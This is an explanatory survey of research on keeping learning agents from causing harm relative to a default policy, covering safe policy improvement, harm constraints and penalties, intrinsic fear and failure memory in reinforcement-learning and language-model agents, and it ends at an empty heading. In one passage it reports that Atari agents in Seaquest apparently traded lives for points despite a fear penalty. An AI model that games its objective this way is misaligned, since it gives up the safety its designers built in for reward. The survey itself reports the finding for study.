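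Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) claim in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, a reply to Mueller and Pearl, that the two analyses of harm always agree, so people who use either will make the same decisions in uncontroversial cases. This is plausible when harms and benefits have equal weight, because then only their difference affects the decision. But the two analyses can't always agree on the amount of harm, since Sarvet and Stensrud's earlier paper describes a treatment that harms some patients without changing the average outcome.

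Sawant and Stensrud raise a different problem, which is that comparing treatments by harm can lead in a circle. They use a made-up tuberculosis example with these results:

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die | 5/6 keep a latent infection |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis | 1/2 recover, with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis | 1/6 recover, without side effects |

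From worst to best, the outcomes are death, extensive resistance, multidrug resistance, latent infection, recovery with side effects and recovery without them. Strong antibiotics harm at most half of patients compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics harm at most half compared with strong ones. A hospital that switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many people as it harms would therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. Yet weak antibiotics harm between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients compared with no treatment.

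The ranking is circular only because the default changes after each switch. If the default is always "no treatment", each option has one harm rate, so the ranking can't be circular. The example also counts how many patients do worse but not how much worse they do. It is a good reason to keep the default fixed and measure the size of losses, but not to stop measuring harm.

### Does putting harm into the reward close the gap?

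Adding a penalty for harm changes the relation between regret and harm. Regret measured on harm-penalised utility is

penalised regret = constant + (1 + λ) × expected harm − expected benefit

The constant is the best achievable penalised score minus the default's value. Harm now has more weight than benefit, but regret still depends only on a difference between the two, so a large enough benefit can offset any amount of harm.

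The penalty does provide a limit, though. The default policy causes no harm relative to itself, so its penalised score is simply its value. The best policy must score at least as high, which means that

expected harm ≤ expected benefit / (1 + λ)

With λ = 9, for example, each unit of expected harm must come with at least ten units of benefit. A policy with a small penalised regret ε meets the same limit once ε is added to the benefit. Without a penalty, low regret guarantees little more than benefits at least as large as the harms.

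Li and colleagues prove a related result for agents that make a series of decisions and penalise the harm rate. If the agent's penalised regret is small, its total harm is close to that of the best policy under the same objective. They assume that the best action is usually clearly better than the second best. The more often the two are nearly tied, the weaker the bound on excess harm. In one typical case, the bound scales with the square root of regret, so cutting it to a tenth requires cutting regret to a hundredth. The bound does not limit how much harm the best policy itself causes, which depends on β.

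Their harm rate can also miss delayed harm, because it compares only the immediate outcome of each action with that of the default action in the same state. The robot that steps towards a ledge and falls one step later loses nothing immediately, so the step has a harm rate of zero. The ordinary part of the objective does count the later fall, but without the extra weight that harm is supposed to have.

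## How is an agent trained to limit harm relative to a default?

To penalise harm during training, developers must estimate what the default would have achieved. They can compare average results, replay each situation in a simulator, or use records of past decisions. Averages can hide losses in individual cases. Developers can find those losses with an accurate simulator, but finding them from records requires an untestable assumption.

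### Improving on an existing policy

A company or hospital usually has a policy in place already, along with records of its results. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, look for a new policy that is guaranteed to do at least as well. They use the records to estimate where each action leads and to bound the error of each estimate. Every model ξ within these bounds counts as possible. They then choose

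π = the policy with the highest value of [ min over ξ of ( V(π; ξ) − V(π₀; ξ) ) ]

where π₀ is the existing policy, or baseline. This is minimax regret with the baseline as the only comparator. The baseline itself scores zero, so the chosen policy can't score less. Petrik and colleagues call a policy "safe" if its true expected return is no lower than the baseline's.

Both values in the formula come from the same model, which makes the comparison less cautious than the usual test. Suppose the market will add or subtract 10 points whichever policy a company follows, and the new policy earns 1 point more than the old one. The new policy then earns −9 or 11, and the old one earns −10 or 10. The usual test compares the new policy's worst result, −9, with the old policy's best, 10, so the new policy fails. Petrik and colleagues compare the two policies under the same market outcome and find an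 improvement of 1 in both cases.

Solving this problem exactly is NP-hard, so one approximation treats the model as exact wherever the baseline acts. This assumption is reasonable when the baseline produced the records, but it weakens the guarantee. If the baseline earns 10 but is estimated from the records to earn 8, an alternative that earns 9 will look like an improvement.

They tested the approximation on a model of customers using a website and on a battery used to buy and sell electricity. With few records, it did much better than the other methods on the website task because it followed the baseline where the model was inaccurate. A planner that treated the estimated model as accurate could do significantly worse than the baseline.

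A strict guarantee requires a lot of data. Under the error bound from Petrik and colleagues, a problem with 100 states and 4 actions needs about 15,700 records of each action in each state to bring the total error in its transition probabilities down to 0.1 with 95% confidence. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more practical method called SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), which changes the baseline only where there are enough records. Suppose a doctor chooses drugs A, B and C in 70%, 20% and 10% of cases, and C has too few records. SPIBB keeps C at 10% and gives the other 90% to whichever of A and B looks better.

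*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) explains that the guarantee for safe policy improvement methods holds with high probability and up to a permitted loss. Most such guarantees cover small problems with a fixed dataset, according to *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025). *Deep SPI* extends the idea to neural networks that keep learning from new experience, but it measures improvement against the agent's current policy, not a fixed default.

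All these guarantees concern average results. A policy's gain over the default is its expected benefit minus its expected harm, so a policy can meet such a guarantee and still leave many people worse off.

### Charging only for avoidable violations

Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, compare the agent with the default case by case. They write each safety limit as a function g that is positive when the agent breaks it. For a vehicle, g might be how far it has gone past a boundary. The ordinary constraint in their setting is

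E[ maxₜ γᵗ·g(sₜ) ] ≤ 0

As in a constrained MDP, a Lagrangian method enforces this by raising the penalty weight as long as the agent violates the limit. However, some starting states make a violation unavoidable. A truck that starts 3 metres from a wall, moving towards it at 10 metres per second, will crash whatever it does, so no policy can satisfy the constraint from there. If training includes enough such starts, the weight keeps rising and destabilises learning. Developers can avoid this by starting agents only in easy situations, such as at rest in the middle of the road, but the agents then get little practice near the limits of safety and may behave dangerously there.

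Vaskov and colleagues instead charge the learner for violations that a default policy, such as braking hard, would have avoided or made less severe. From each state,

harm = E[ max( 0, G(learner) − max(0, G(default)) ) ]

where G is the largest discounted value of g from that state onward. The definition adapts the one from Richens and colleagues, but follows each path into the future instead of comparing a single outcome. It therefore counts the robot's step towards the ledge as harmful if standing still would have prevented the later fall. The table shows how the charge works.

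| Situation | G for the default | G for the learner | Violation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop before the wall | −5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the default stops in time | −5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both crash equally hard | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Both crash, the learner harder | 10 | 12 | 12 | 2 |

Without the inner maximum, the learner in the first row would be penalized 4 points for stopping closer to the wall than the default, although both stopped safely.

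They also considered two weaker constraints. One requires the learner's average violation over all starting states to be no higher than the default's. A learner can satisfy it while causing crashes from some starts if it prevents enough crashes from others. The other constraint compares the learner with the default separately in each state, but still averages over chance. Suppose a road is equally likely to be dry or icy. The default has a violation of 4 on ice and none on a dry road, while the learner has the reverse. Both average 2, so this constraint permits the learner's policy. But the policy's expected harm is 2, because half the time the road is dry and the learner's violation is 4 higher than the default's.

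### Replaying the same events

To compute harm, one has to know what the default would have done under the same conditions. Vaskov and colleagues treat the next state as a fixed function of the current state, the action and random noise, so a simulator can repeat the noise with different actions. Training works as follows:

1. The learner acts for 24 steps while the simulator records the random events, such as disturbances to the vehicle's controls.
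2. From each state the learner visited, the simulator runs the default for four or five steps with the same random events.
3. A neural network estimates the worst violation the default would have later. A setting λ determines how much the replayed steps count relative to the network's estimates, which average over chance.
4. The algorithm calculates the harm, and PPO makes actions less likely if they lead to more harm than the learner's average from that state.

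If the noise can't be observed, developers have to infer it from what happened, which is much harder. The experiments avoided this problem by giving the algorithm full access to the simulator. The extra calculations lengthened training by 5% on one task and 25% on the other.

In the first task, a rover drove round a U-shaped track with uncertain grip. In the second, a truck parked its trailer among obstacles. In both tasks, the default was to brake as hard as possible, and the rover's default also steered it towards the middle of the track. Vaskov and colleagues tested 20,000 agents from random starting situations. The default would have broken the limit in 50% of these situations on the track and 22% in the parking task. "Success" below is the chance of reaching the goal safely from a start that the default could handle. "Harm" is the chance of causing any harm.

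| Training constraint | Rover: success | Rover: harm | Parking: success | Parking: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of violation, easy starts only | 92% | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| Chance of violation, easy starts only | 96% | 5% | 91% | 16% |
| Average violation no higher than the default's | 96% | 6% | 79% | 23% |
| Violation compared with the default in each state | 97% | 5% | 90% | 14% |
| Size of harm | 96% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
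| Chance of harm | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |

The parking results show that comparing overall averages can fail badly. Constraining harm did best on both tasks, but the best version of the constraint differed between them. On the track, limiting the size of harm was no better from easy starts than limiting the chance of a violation. In the parking task, limiting the chance of harm did worse than limiting its size. Vaskov and colleagues explain that an agent can avoid all harm there only by braking at exactly the maximum rate, which PPO rarely tries because it samples actions at random around an average. Their tables omit the spread between training runs, so small differences may be noise.

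The constraint required zero harm, but even the better version caused harm in 11% of parking runs, so training with this method doesn't guarantee that an agent will meet the constraint.

### Estimating a harm penalty from records

Hospitals can't replay a patient's illness with a different drug. Li and colleagues estimate harm from records of patients' conditions, treatments and outcomes instead, in two stages. The first stage fits one regression to predict the mean outcome and another to predict the squared errors, which give the variance. Together with an assumed correlation ρ between a patient's outcomes under the two actions (a model called a Gaussian copula), these give HR(x, a), the harm rate of action a relative to the default for patients in state x. The first stage then replaces each recorded outcome Y with an adjusted reward:

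R = Y − β × HR(x, a)

For example, if a drug's harm rate is 16%, a patient's recorded outcome is 5.2 and β is 3, the adjusted reward is about 4.7. The deduction is the same for every patient who took the drug in that state, whether or not it harmed them, because the records don't show who was harmed.

The second stage, fitted Q-iteration, learns a policy from the adjusted records without trying anything on new patients. It starts with a rough estimate of the Q-values, often zero. For each record, it adds the adjusted reward to the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and then fits a new Q-function to these totals. If the best next action is worth 20 and the discount is 0.9, the total in the example is about 22.7. After repeating these steps for K rounds, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

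Penalising harm this way gives the same policy as maximising outcomes under a suitable cap on total harm. Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, had shown this for single decisions with two possible outcomes, where the best rule treats a group only if

benefit rate > (1 + β) × harm rate

In one example, a drug helps 80% of one group and harms the other 20%, while it helps 60% of a second group and harms nobody. The average gain is the same in both groups, but an agent following the rule stops treating the first group once the harm penalty β reaches 3.

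### From a regret bound to a harm bound

Li and colleagues bound the regret of the learned policy, measured on the adjusted reward. With high probability, it is at most

4ε√d / [λ₀(1 − γ)²] + 2C·d·M·κ·log n / [λ₀(1 − γ)³√n] + 2γᴷ(M + β) / (1 − γ)²

- The first term comes from errors in the estimated harm rate, which are of size ε. Here d is the number of features used to predict Q-values, and λ₀ measures how well the records cover them.
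- The second term comes from having only n records. M is the largest possible outcome, C is a constant, and κ sets the level of confidence.
- The third term comes from starting with the wrong Q-values. At a discount of 0.9 and with M + β = 10, it falls from about 10 after 50 rounds to 0.05 after 100.

The first term of the bound is the most doubtful. An error in the harm rate changes the adjusted reward by β times that error, so the term should grow with β, but the published bound omits this factor. Collecting more records won't remove the error if ρ is wrong.

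Li and colleagues' second theorem turns this regret bound into a bound on excess harm, provided that close decisions are rare. Let Δ(x) be the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions. The margin condition is

P( 0 < Δ(x) < t ) ≤ C_Δ·tᵅ for every t > 0

A larger α means fewer close decisions. The proof divides the states where the learned policy picks the wrong action into two groups. States with a gap below t are rare by assumption. In the others, each mistake costs at least t, so low regret leaves room for only a few. Choosing t to balance the two gives

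excess harm ≤ 2(C_Δ + 1)/(1 − γ) × [ (1 − γ) × regret ]^(α/(α+1))

If γ is 0.9, regret is 0.001, and C_Δ and α are both 1, the learned policy picks the wrong action in at most 2% of the states it visits. Its excess harm is at most 0.4, on a scale where the maximum total is 10. If α is 3 instead, the bound on excess harm falls to 0.04.

The proof also works only if there are no exact ties, which the stated condition doesn't rule out. If a harmful action has just enough extra benefit over a harmless one to offset the harm penalty, choosing it adds no regret.

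### What the penalty changed

Li and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data. The table gives their results for a simple linear environment, where "harm" is the average size of the loss.

| Policy | Outcome | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| β = 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| β = 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
| β = 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |
| Random actions | 1.548 | 0.134 |

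A small penalty removes almost half the harm and lowers the outcome by less than 2%. Raising β from 0.3 to 0.9 halves the outcome, making it worse than acting at random, and reduces harm almost no further. In a second, nonlinear environment, a penalty of 0.8 reduced harm from 0.096 to 0.038 and the outcome from 3.78 to 3.43.

These tests set ρ to 1, which is correct for the simulated data because the same random noise affects a patient's outcome under either action, so they don't show what happens when ρ is wrong. The regret bound assumes a linear Q-function, but the experiments used a small neural network.

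Li and colleagues varied both β and ρ on the synthetic HIV records. Without a penalty, the policy scored 6.06 and had a harm rate of 26.8%. Each cell below gives the outcome and harm rate with the penalty.

| Penalty | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 3 | 5.32, 12.2% | 5.32, 12.6% | 5.70, 13.0% |
| β = 5 | 5.11, 8.1% | 5.09, 10.9% | 5.25, 11.3% |
| β = 7 | 5.10, 6.5% | 4.90, 6.5% | 5.07, 7.7% |

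With β = 7, the harm rate falls by more than 70% for every value of ρ, while the outcome falls by 16% to 19%. However, the reported harm rates don't fall as ρ rises, even though a higher correlation usually means less harm when the treatment is better on average. This is another sign that Li and colleagues measured harm with one fixed ρ, whichever value they used in training. If so, training with ρ = 1 would underestimate harm and produce a policy that takes more risks.

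The evaluation also misses much of the sequential problem because it doesn't show what condition patients would have been in after years under the learned policy. It selects records in which the doctor chose the same treatment as the policy, and gives more weight to treatments that doctors rarely chose. But it makes this correction separately for each month, so it estimates only immediate outcomes for patients in the conditions that their historical treatment had produced.

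### Avoiding a guess about the correlation

*Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) describes limiting harm as a decision under partial identification, meaning that even unlimited data may narrow the harm rate only to a range. *What's the Harm?* (2022) derives the narrowest range that the available information about patients allows. Wu and colleagues suggest training with the upper bound of the range, a quantile of that bound, or a range of correlations that experts consider plausible.

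Even a rough judgement about patients can lower the highest possible harm rate. In the earlier trial, where 80% of patients survived with treatment and 50% without, the maximum falls from 20% to 10% if patients who would survive untreated are at least as likely as the others to survive with treatment.

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, avoid choosing a correlation. For each person, they test the hypothesis that treatment would cause harm, and treat only if the evidence against that hypothesis is strong enough. Since nobody can observe harm directly, they calibrate the test with observable proxies. For example, a treated patient who survived can't have been harmed, but one who died might have been. With data from a randomised experiment, the chance of harming a new person is at most a chosen level α, even with a small sample and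 a poor model of outcomes. At α = 5%, the expected number harmed among 1,000 new people is at most 50. This guarantee is stronger than Li and colleagues', but it covers only a single decision with two possible outcomes.

### When the default is harmful

| | Baseline regret | Harm constraint | Harm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers need | Records and a bound on the model's errors | A simulator that can repeat random events, and a default policy | Records that include everything affecting both treatment and outcome, and a value for ρ |
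| What they can guarantee | An expected return at least as high as the baseline's | No fixed limit on harm after training | Harm close to that of the best policy under the penalty, if the assumptions hold |

None of these methods checks whether the default is good. Baseline regret rewards improvement on a harmful policy, but only where the records support a change. If a hospital has almost always given the same harmful drug, it has few records of the alternatives, so a policy trained with SPIBB will keep prescribing the drug.

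A poor default weakens a harm constraint. The truck's default brakes without steering, so the constraint does not penalize a crash that the learner could have avoided only by steering. Vaskov and colleagues acknowledge that a default with evasive steering would be better, though they found that their simple default didn't make the agent less safe in these tests.

A harm penalty can discourage an agent from abandoning a harmful default. Suppose the hospital's default is treatment 2 from the earlier example, which causes fatal allergic reactions. Treatment 1 has the same survival rate without the reactions, but its harm rate relative to treatment 2 is 16%. The penalty lowers treatment 1's score by 0.16β, so the agent keeps giving treatment 2. A strict harm constraint would also rule out the switch. Baseline regret would allow the switch but give the agent no reason to make it.

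## What can an agent's own memory of failures prevent?

A neural network that has learned to avoid a cliff can forget how because it no longer falls off. None of the harm penalties or constraints above prevents this by itself, so some researchers give agents a separate record of their failures. These records have stopped some mistakes from recurring, but a record is empty until something has gone wrong, and it helps only if it changes what the agent does next.

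### How a learning agent forgets danger

A deep Q-network learns from its replay buffer, which usually holds only recent experience. Early in training the agent crashes often, so the buffer contains many crashes and the network learns to give the actions before them low values. The agent then crashes less, and newer, safer experience replaces the old crashes in the buffer. After that, nothing in the training data keeps those values low. They drift as the network adjusts to other states, until the agent rates a dangerous action highly enough to choose it and crashes again.

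Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, named the problem after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to push a boulder uphill forever. They point out that a large penalty for crashing doesn't help, because the agent discards the penalty from its buffer along with the crash. Keeping all past experience only slows the forgetting. If an agent has crashed 100 times in 10 million steps and trains on random batches of 32, it sees a crash about once every 3,000 updates, and less often the longer it drives safely. An agent that stores a separate value for every state in a table doesn't have this problem, because updating one state's value leaves the others unchanged.

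The simplest demonstration is a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves about 0.01 left or right at each step, with random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, so being higher up the hill earns more, but a player who goes past either end falls off and the episode ends. Walking right from the middle earns about 37 points before the fall. A player who hovers around 0.9 earns that much in 42 steps and can keep going. A deep Q-network soon learns to avoid the edge, but with further training it ends up always moving right.

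### Learning to fear the approach

The remedy of Lipton and colleagues, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe is near. It works as follows:

1. When a catastrophe happens, the agent copies the last k states before it into a danger buffer. Earlier states from the episode go into a safe buffer. The number k is the "fear radius".
2. The fear model F learns to tell the two kinds of state apart, from batches drawn half from each buffer. Catastrophes are rare enough that the danger buffer never has to discard any.
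3. The Q-network learns from a target that includes a penalty for frightening states:

target = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and λ is the "fear factor", which sets the size of the penalty. The published formula leaves out the discount γ, probably by oversight. Suppose the reward is 1, the best next action is worth 30, γ is 0.9 and λ is 40. If F gives the next state a score of 0.6, the target falls from 28 to 4.

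Lipton and colleagues describe F as the probability of a catastrophe within k steps, but training on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states inflates F. If one state in 1,000 is dangerous overall, a state with a true risk of 1% scores about 91%. The agent is therefore more cautious than it would be if F were the true probability, and λ has to partly correct for that.

The penalty changes what the agent is maximising, so it could cost reward. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the fear model is perfect, then

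average reward of π\* − average reward of the fearful policy ≤ λε

where ε is the probability that the optimal policy π\* is in a danger state. This is a bound on regret per step. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, fear costs at most 0.005 per step. With λ = 40, the value used in Adventure Seeker, the bound guarantees nothing once ε exceeds 2.5%. It also places no limit on how often the agent fails.

The bound is useful only when the best policy stays well away from danger, which is doubtful in one of the paper's examples. A robot barber gets better feedback for a closer shave, so the best shave is very close to a cut. If the optimal policy spends a fifth of its time in the danger zone, setting λ = 0.5 may lower the reward by a tenth of the maximum.

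A second theorem shows that the loss caused by errors in the fear model shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of labelled states, but the proof has a constant of 3,200. For a classifier with a VC dimension of 100, the upper bound on the error rate stays above 100% until the agent has about 330,000 labelled states, which is awkward for a method meant to keep catastrophes rare.

### What intrinsic fear achieved

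These experiments are from the early years of deep reinforcement learning, and the networks for the simple games had one hidden layer of 128 units. In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs, while the agent with the ordinary network kept dying periodically.

The fear radius mattered a great deal in Cart-Pole, in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps and others failed repeatedly. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, when the pole was already certain to fall. When Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 20 instead, the fearful agents did far better than ordinary ones.

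Replaying catastrophes more often, without a fear model, did no better than the ordinary network. This suggests that the agent has to recognise when it is approaching a catastrophe as well as remember past ones.

Fear raised the reward in three Atari games where every lost life counted as a catastrophe, but its effect on safety varied. In Asteroids, the fearful agents also lost fewer lives. In Seaquest, they lost lives about as often as agents without fear, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that the fearful agents had found a way to trade lives for points. The fear factor in these games was only 0.5, so a large enough reward could outweigh it.

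### When a warning comes too late

The idea of a dead end, a state from which every course of action leads to catastrophe, helps explain the Cart-Pole result. Suppose a truck approaches a wall at 10 metres per second and needs 10 metres to stop. If it can't steer away, every position closer than that is a dead end. At ten decisions a second, the truck moves 1 metre per decision, so a fear radius of 5 covers only the last 5 metres, where it is too late to stop. A radius of 20 covers the last 20 metres, which leaves time to brake.

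An agent can avoid choosing a radius by learning the risk of each action directly:

risk(s, a) = chance of catastrophe at the next step + E[ min over a′ of risk(s′, a′) if there was none ]

The minimum assumes that the agent will act as safely as it can from then on, so a dead end is a state where even the safest action has a risk of 1. Suppose the road has a 30% chance of ice, which doubles the truck's stopping distance. Between 10 and 20 metres from the wall, even braking at once has a risk of 30%. If the permitted risk is 10%, the truck has to start braking at least 20 metres away. The positions just before the 20-metre mark form a recovery zone, where a cautious recovery policy takes over from the one that seeks reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) cites Thananjeyan and colleagues (2021) among the researchers who train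 agents to avoid actions that may lead to unsafe states.

The handover resembles SOOPER's, but SOOPER starts with a trusted policy. A risk estimate learned from the agent's own crashes is unreliable until the agent has had some crashes.

### Paying for resemblance

Risk and cost estimates tend to be too low even when the data are good. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the network's estimate of each is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower estimate will be 8 three times out of four, so an agent that chooses the action with the lower estimate will expect an average cost of 9. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that two standard methods for constrained MDPs consistently gave estimates below the true costs, averaged over 1,000 episodes.

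Their remedy, MICE, keeps a store of unsafe states and charges the agent extra for entering similar ones:

extra cost = √( Σ over the nearest stored states of ξ / (distance² + ξ) ), with ξ = 0.001

A stored state at a distance of 0.01 contributes 0.91 to the sum, and one at 0.1 contributes 0.09, so only close matches add much to it. A weight on the extra cost rises when the agent has been underestimating costs and falls when it has been overestimating them. Gao and colleagues report significantly fewer constraint violations, with rewards comparable to those of other methods.

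However, MICE's memory holds only the unsafe states from the previous round of training, so that it stays relevant to the current policy. If the agent behaves safely for a round, it adds nothing to the memory and presumably loses its protection against the dangers it had stored. MICE corrects a bias in the estimates but doesn't obviously break the cycle that Lipton and colleagues described.

Penalizing states that resemble past failures can also make an agent avoid harmless situations. A distance measure counts all differences equally. If the color of a traffic light is one of hundreds of numbers describing the state, a junction with a red light may therefore register as almost identical to the same junction with a green one. An agent that crashed on red could learn to avoid the junction altogether and never find out that green is safe.

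*Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025) describes a related problem in people, whose learned reflex to withdraw from unpleasant things improves safety but conflicts with learning what their actions lead to. It proposes that uncertainty about the outcome should determine how strongly the reflex acts, and reports a basic test of this with people in virtual reality. A similar rule might help MICE, whose weight currently depends on errors in the cost estimate.

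### Dangers that depend on what came before

A stored state can't capture every danger. A motor may be able to run at full power for one minute but not for ten, and a single reading of its speed doesn't show how long it has been running. Low and Kumar therefore train a safety model on whole stretches of behaviour that a person or program has labelled safe or unsafe. A recurrent network reads the states and actions in order and summarises the history so far as h. It then estimates the probability that each step is safe:

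P(whole run is safe) = Πₜ P(step t is safe | sₜ, hₜ, aₜ)

If a single step has a 5% chance of being safe, the whole run has at most a 5% chance of being safe. Judging each step separately also lets the learning algorithm locate where a run went wrong, which a single label for the whole run doesn't.

The agent then maximises reward while keeping the expected share of safe runs above a threshold. Its policy takes both the current state and the summary h as input. Without h, the policy couldn't fully satisfy the constraint, because it had no information about how close the agent was to breaking a rule that depends on past events.

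In their experiments, Low and Kumar collected the labelled examples from an agent trained without a safety constraint. Developers could do this in a simulator or use old accident records, but some agent or person has to fail before there are examples to label.

### Regret in place of a longer memory

An agent can also use regret to choose actions when its current observation leaves something out. *Regret Minimization for Partially Observable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Keutzer and Levine, 2018) bases its method on counterfactual regret minimisation, which game theorists developed for games with hidden information, such as poker. In the basic version, the player keeps a running total for each action in each situation it can distinguish. The total records how much better that action would have done than the player's usual mixture of actions. The player then chooses among the actions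 with positive totals, in proportion to them. If the totals are 2 for turning left, 6 for going forward and −3 for turning right, the player turns left a quarter of the time, goes forward the rest of the time and never turns right.

Value-based agents usually assume that the observation reveals the true state. When it doesn't, developers often give the agent recent observations or a recurrent network. The regret totals don't require this assumption because each averages over all the hidden circumstances in which the agent met the same observation. Jin and colleagues train a network to approximate an "advantage-like" version of these totals. They report that this method substantially outperformed strong existing methods at navigating three-dimensional worlds in Doom and Minecraft, and in versions of Doom and Pong with partly hidden objects.

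That is a success for regret, but it doesn't replace memory. If two corridors look the same and only one has a pit, the totals lead the agent to the best compromise between them, while an agent that remembers which way it turned can avoid the pit. There is also no obvious reason why a network that approximates regret should be immune to forgetting. If the agent stops visiting a dangerous place, its estimate of the regret there could drift just as a Q-value does.

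### Reading about a failure and repeating it

Language-model agents, which use a text-generating model to carry out tasks step by step, usually record their failures as text. When a call to a program or database fails, the agent's software adds the call and the error message to the transcript, which the model reads before trying again.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether this record makes the same call less likely. The corrective gain is

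G = log P(failed call | transcript before the attempt) − log P(failed call | transcript with the failure)

A positive G means the record discourages repetition. G was negative in all six models tested, which ranged from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When Gumaan compared four possible calls, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't mention success or failure. The effect was still 83% as large. Language models tend to copy text in their context, and the exact wording of the failed call was enough to trigger this. The error message made only a small difference, and in one of the two test environments it helped slightly.

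Telling the model not to repeat a failed call didn't reduce repetition. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it restored the situation in which the model had made the mistake. The replay buffer does something similar, more slowly. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. The software can also block the model from writing the exact text of a failed call again. This adds no overhead, but the model may then try a slightly different call that fails too.

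These models are very small by 2026 standards, and the figures may not hold for large ones. *Hell or High Water* (2025) also found that language-model agents don't reliably switch to a backup plan when told plainly that a function is unavailable. But among open-weight models, those with 70 billion parameters did much better than smaller ones.

### Do stored lessons stop repeat failures?

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tests whether stored lessons stop agents from repeating failures, using 185 tasks that agents had previously failed, taken from three benchmarks. The agent repairs each mistake, stores a lesson and then attempts the task three more times. Requiring success on all three attempts helps rule out luck, since an agent that solves a task half the time has only a one-in-eight chance of solving it three times in a row. With the stored lessons, the share of tasks solved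 all three times rose from 9.7% to 18.9%, or from about 18 tasks to 35. This is good evidence that lessons can help, but the agent still failed at least once on about 150 of the 185 tasks.

The lessons also have to carry over to similar tasks. In a 500-task run, *DeepEdu-F* (2026) counted 142 failures, of which 115 resembled at least one later failure, even though the agent added a lesson after each failure. There was no matching run without lessons for comparison, so the lessons may still have prevented other failures. The proposed fix is to keep the failures themselves and consult similar ones when working out what went wrong.

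Task success is a crude measure of whether memory prevents repeated failures, because an agent can repeat a harmful action and still complete its task. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) scores task success and repeated failures separately for agents in simulated homes. For example, it counts a recurrence when an agent reopens a drawer it has learned is unusable, whether or not the agent completes the task. *MemArbiter* (2026) reports that its method, which changes what an agent sees from its memory after a failure, had the fewest repeated actions among the methods compared. Its tests don't isolate the cause, so it claims only an association between the method and fewer repeated actions.

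### When the memory holds the mistake

Stored lessons can be wrong. An agent that once found a mug in the fridge might record the rule "look for mugs in the fridge". It then searches the fridge first on later tasks, so its records fill with fridge searches. If someone deletes the rule, the agent may infer it again from those records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction".

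Their alternative keeps records of what the agent did and how it turned out, but no rules. For each new task, the agent reads similar records directly or uses them to write temporary guidance, which it then discards. It chooses based on how well each option has worked on similar tasks, with a bonus for options it has tried less. Selection methods like this often have a regret bound, but Wang and colleagues say that theirs has none. The table shows success rates on new tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, for three language models.

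| What the agent keeps | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ReAct) | 9.4% | 27.2% | 44.2% |
| Records | 20.0% | 43.8% | 51.7% |
| Rules | 18.9% | 34.0% | 46.7% |
| Records and rules | 7.2% | 36.3% | 56.3% |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 30.6% | 52.6% | 54.1% |

Temporary guidance came first in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark that Wang and colleagues tested. Keeping both records and rules had the highest average for Gemma, but its lead over temporary guidance was well within the spread between runs. For Llama-4-Scout, keeping both was slightly worse than keeping nothing. Wang and colleagues measured success, not repeated failures, and they describe their evidence for error reproduction as an association between older rules and newer ones. Discarding the guidance can't fully prevent errors from being reproduced, because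 the records still show what the agent did while following it.

Robots can copy errors directly from their memory. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) examines 93 failures in 510 test episodes with a fixed memory. In 41 of them, at least a quarter of the points the robot moved to were within a centimetre of coordinates in its memory. But on a nut-tightening task, all 14 successes relied on stored coordinates as heavily as the 6 failures did. The memory contained coordinates for the robot to use, but no information about when using them would fail.

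## Can memory kept outside the agent stop harm from recurring?

An agent loses its stored lessons when someone resets or replaces it. Some operators can keep those lessons in the agent's environment instead. A video site, for example, can limit how far a clip spreads, whichever program recommends it. A 2026 method called Regret-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO) makes it harder for activity to reach places where it has caused harm before. In simulation, RAPO cut the recurrence of a harmful cascade by about two-thirds, but it had a form of control the competing methods lacked.

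### From delayed harm to a lasting scar

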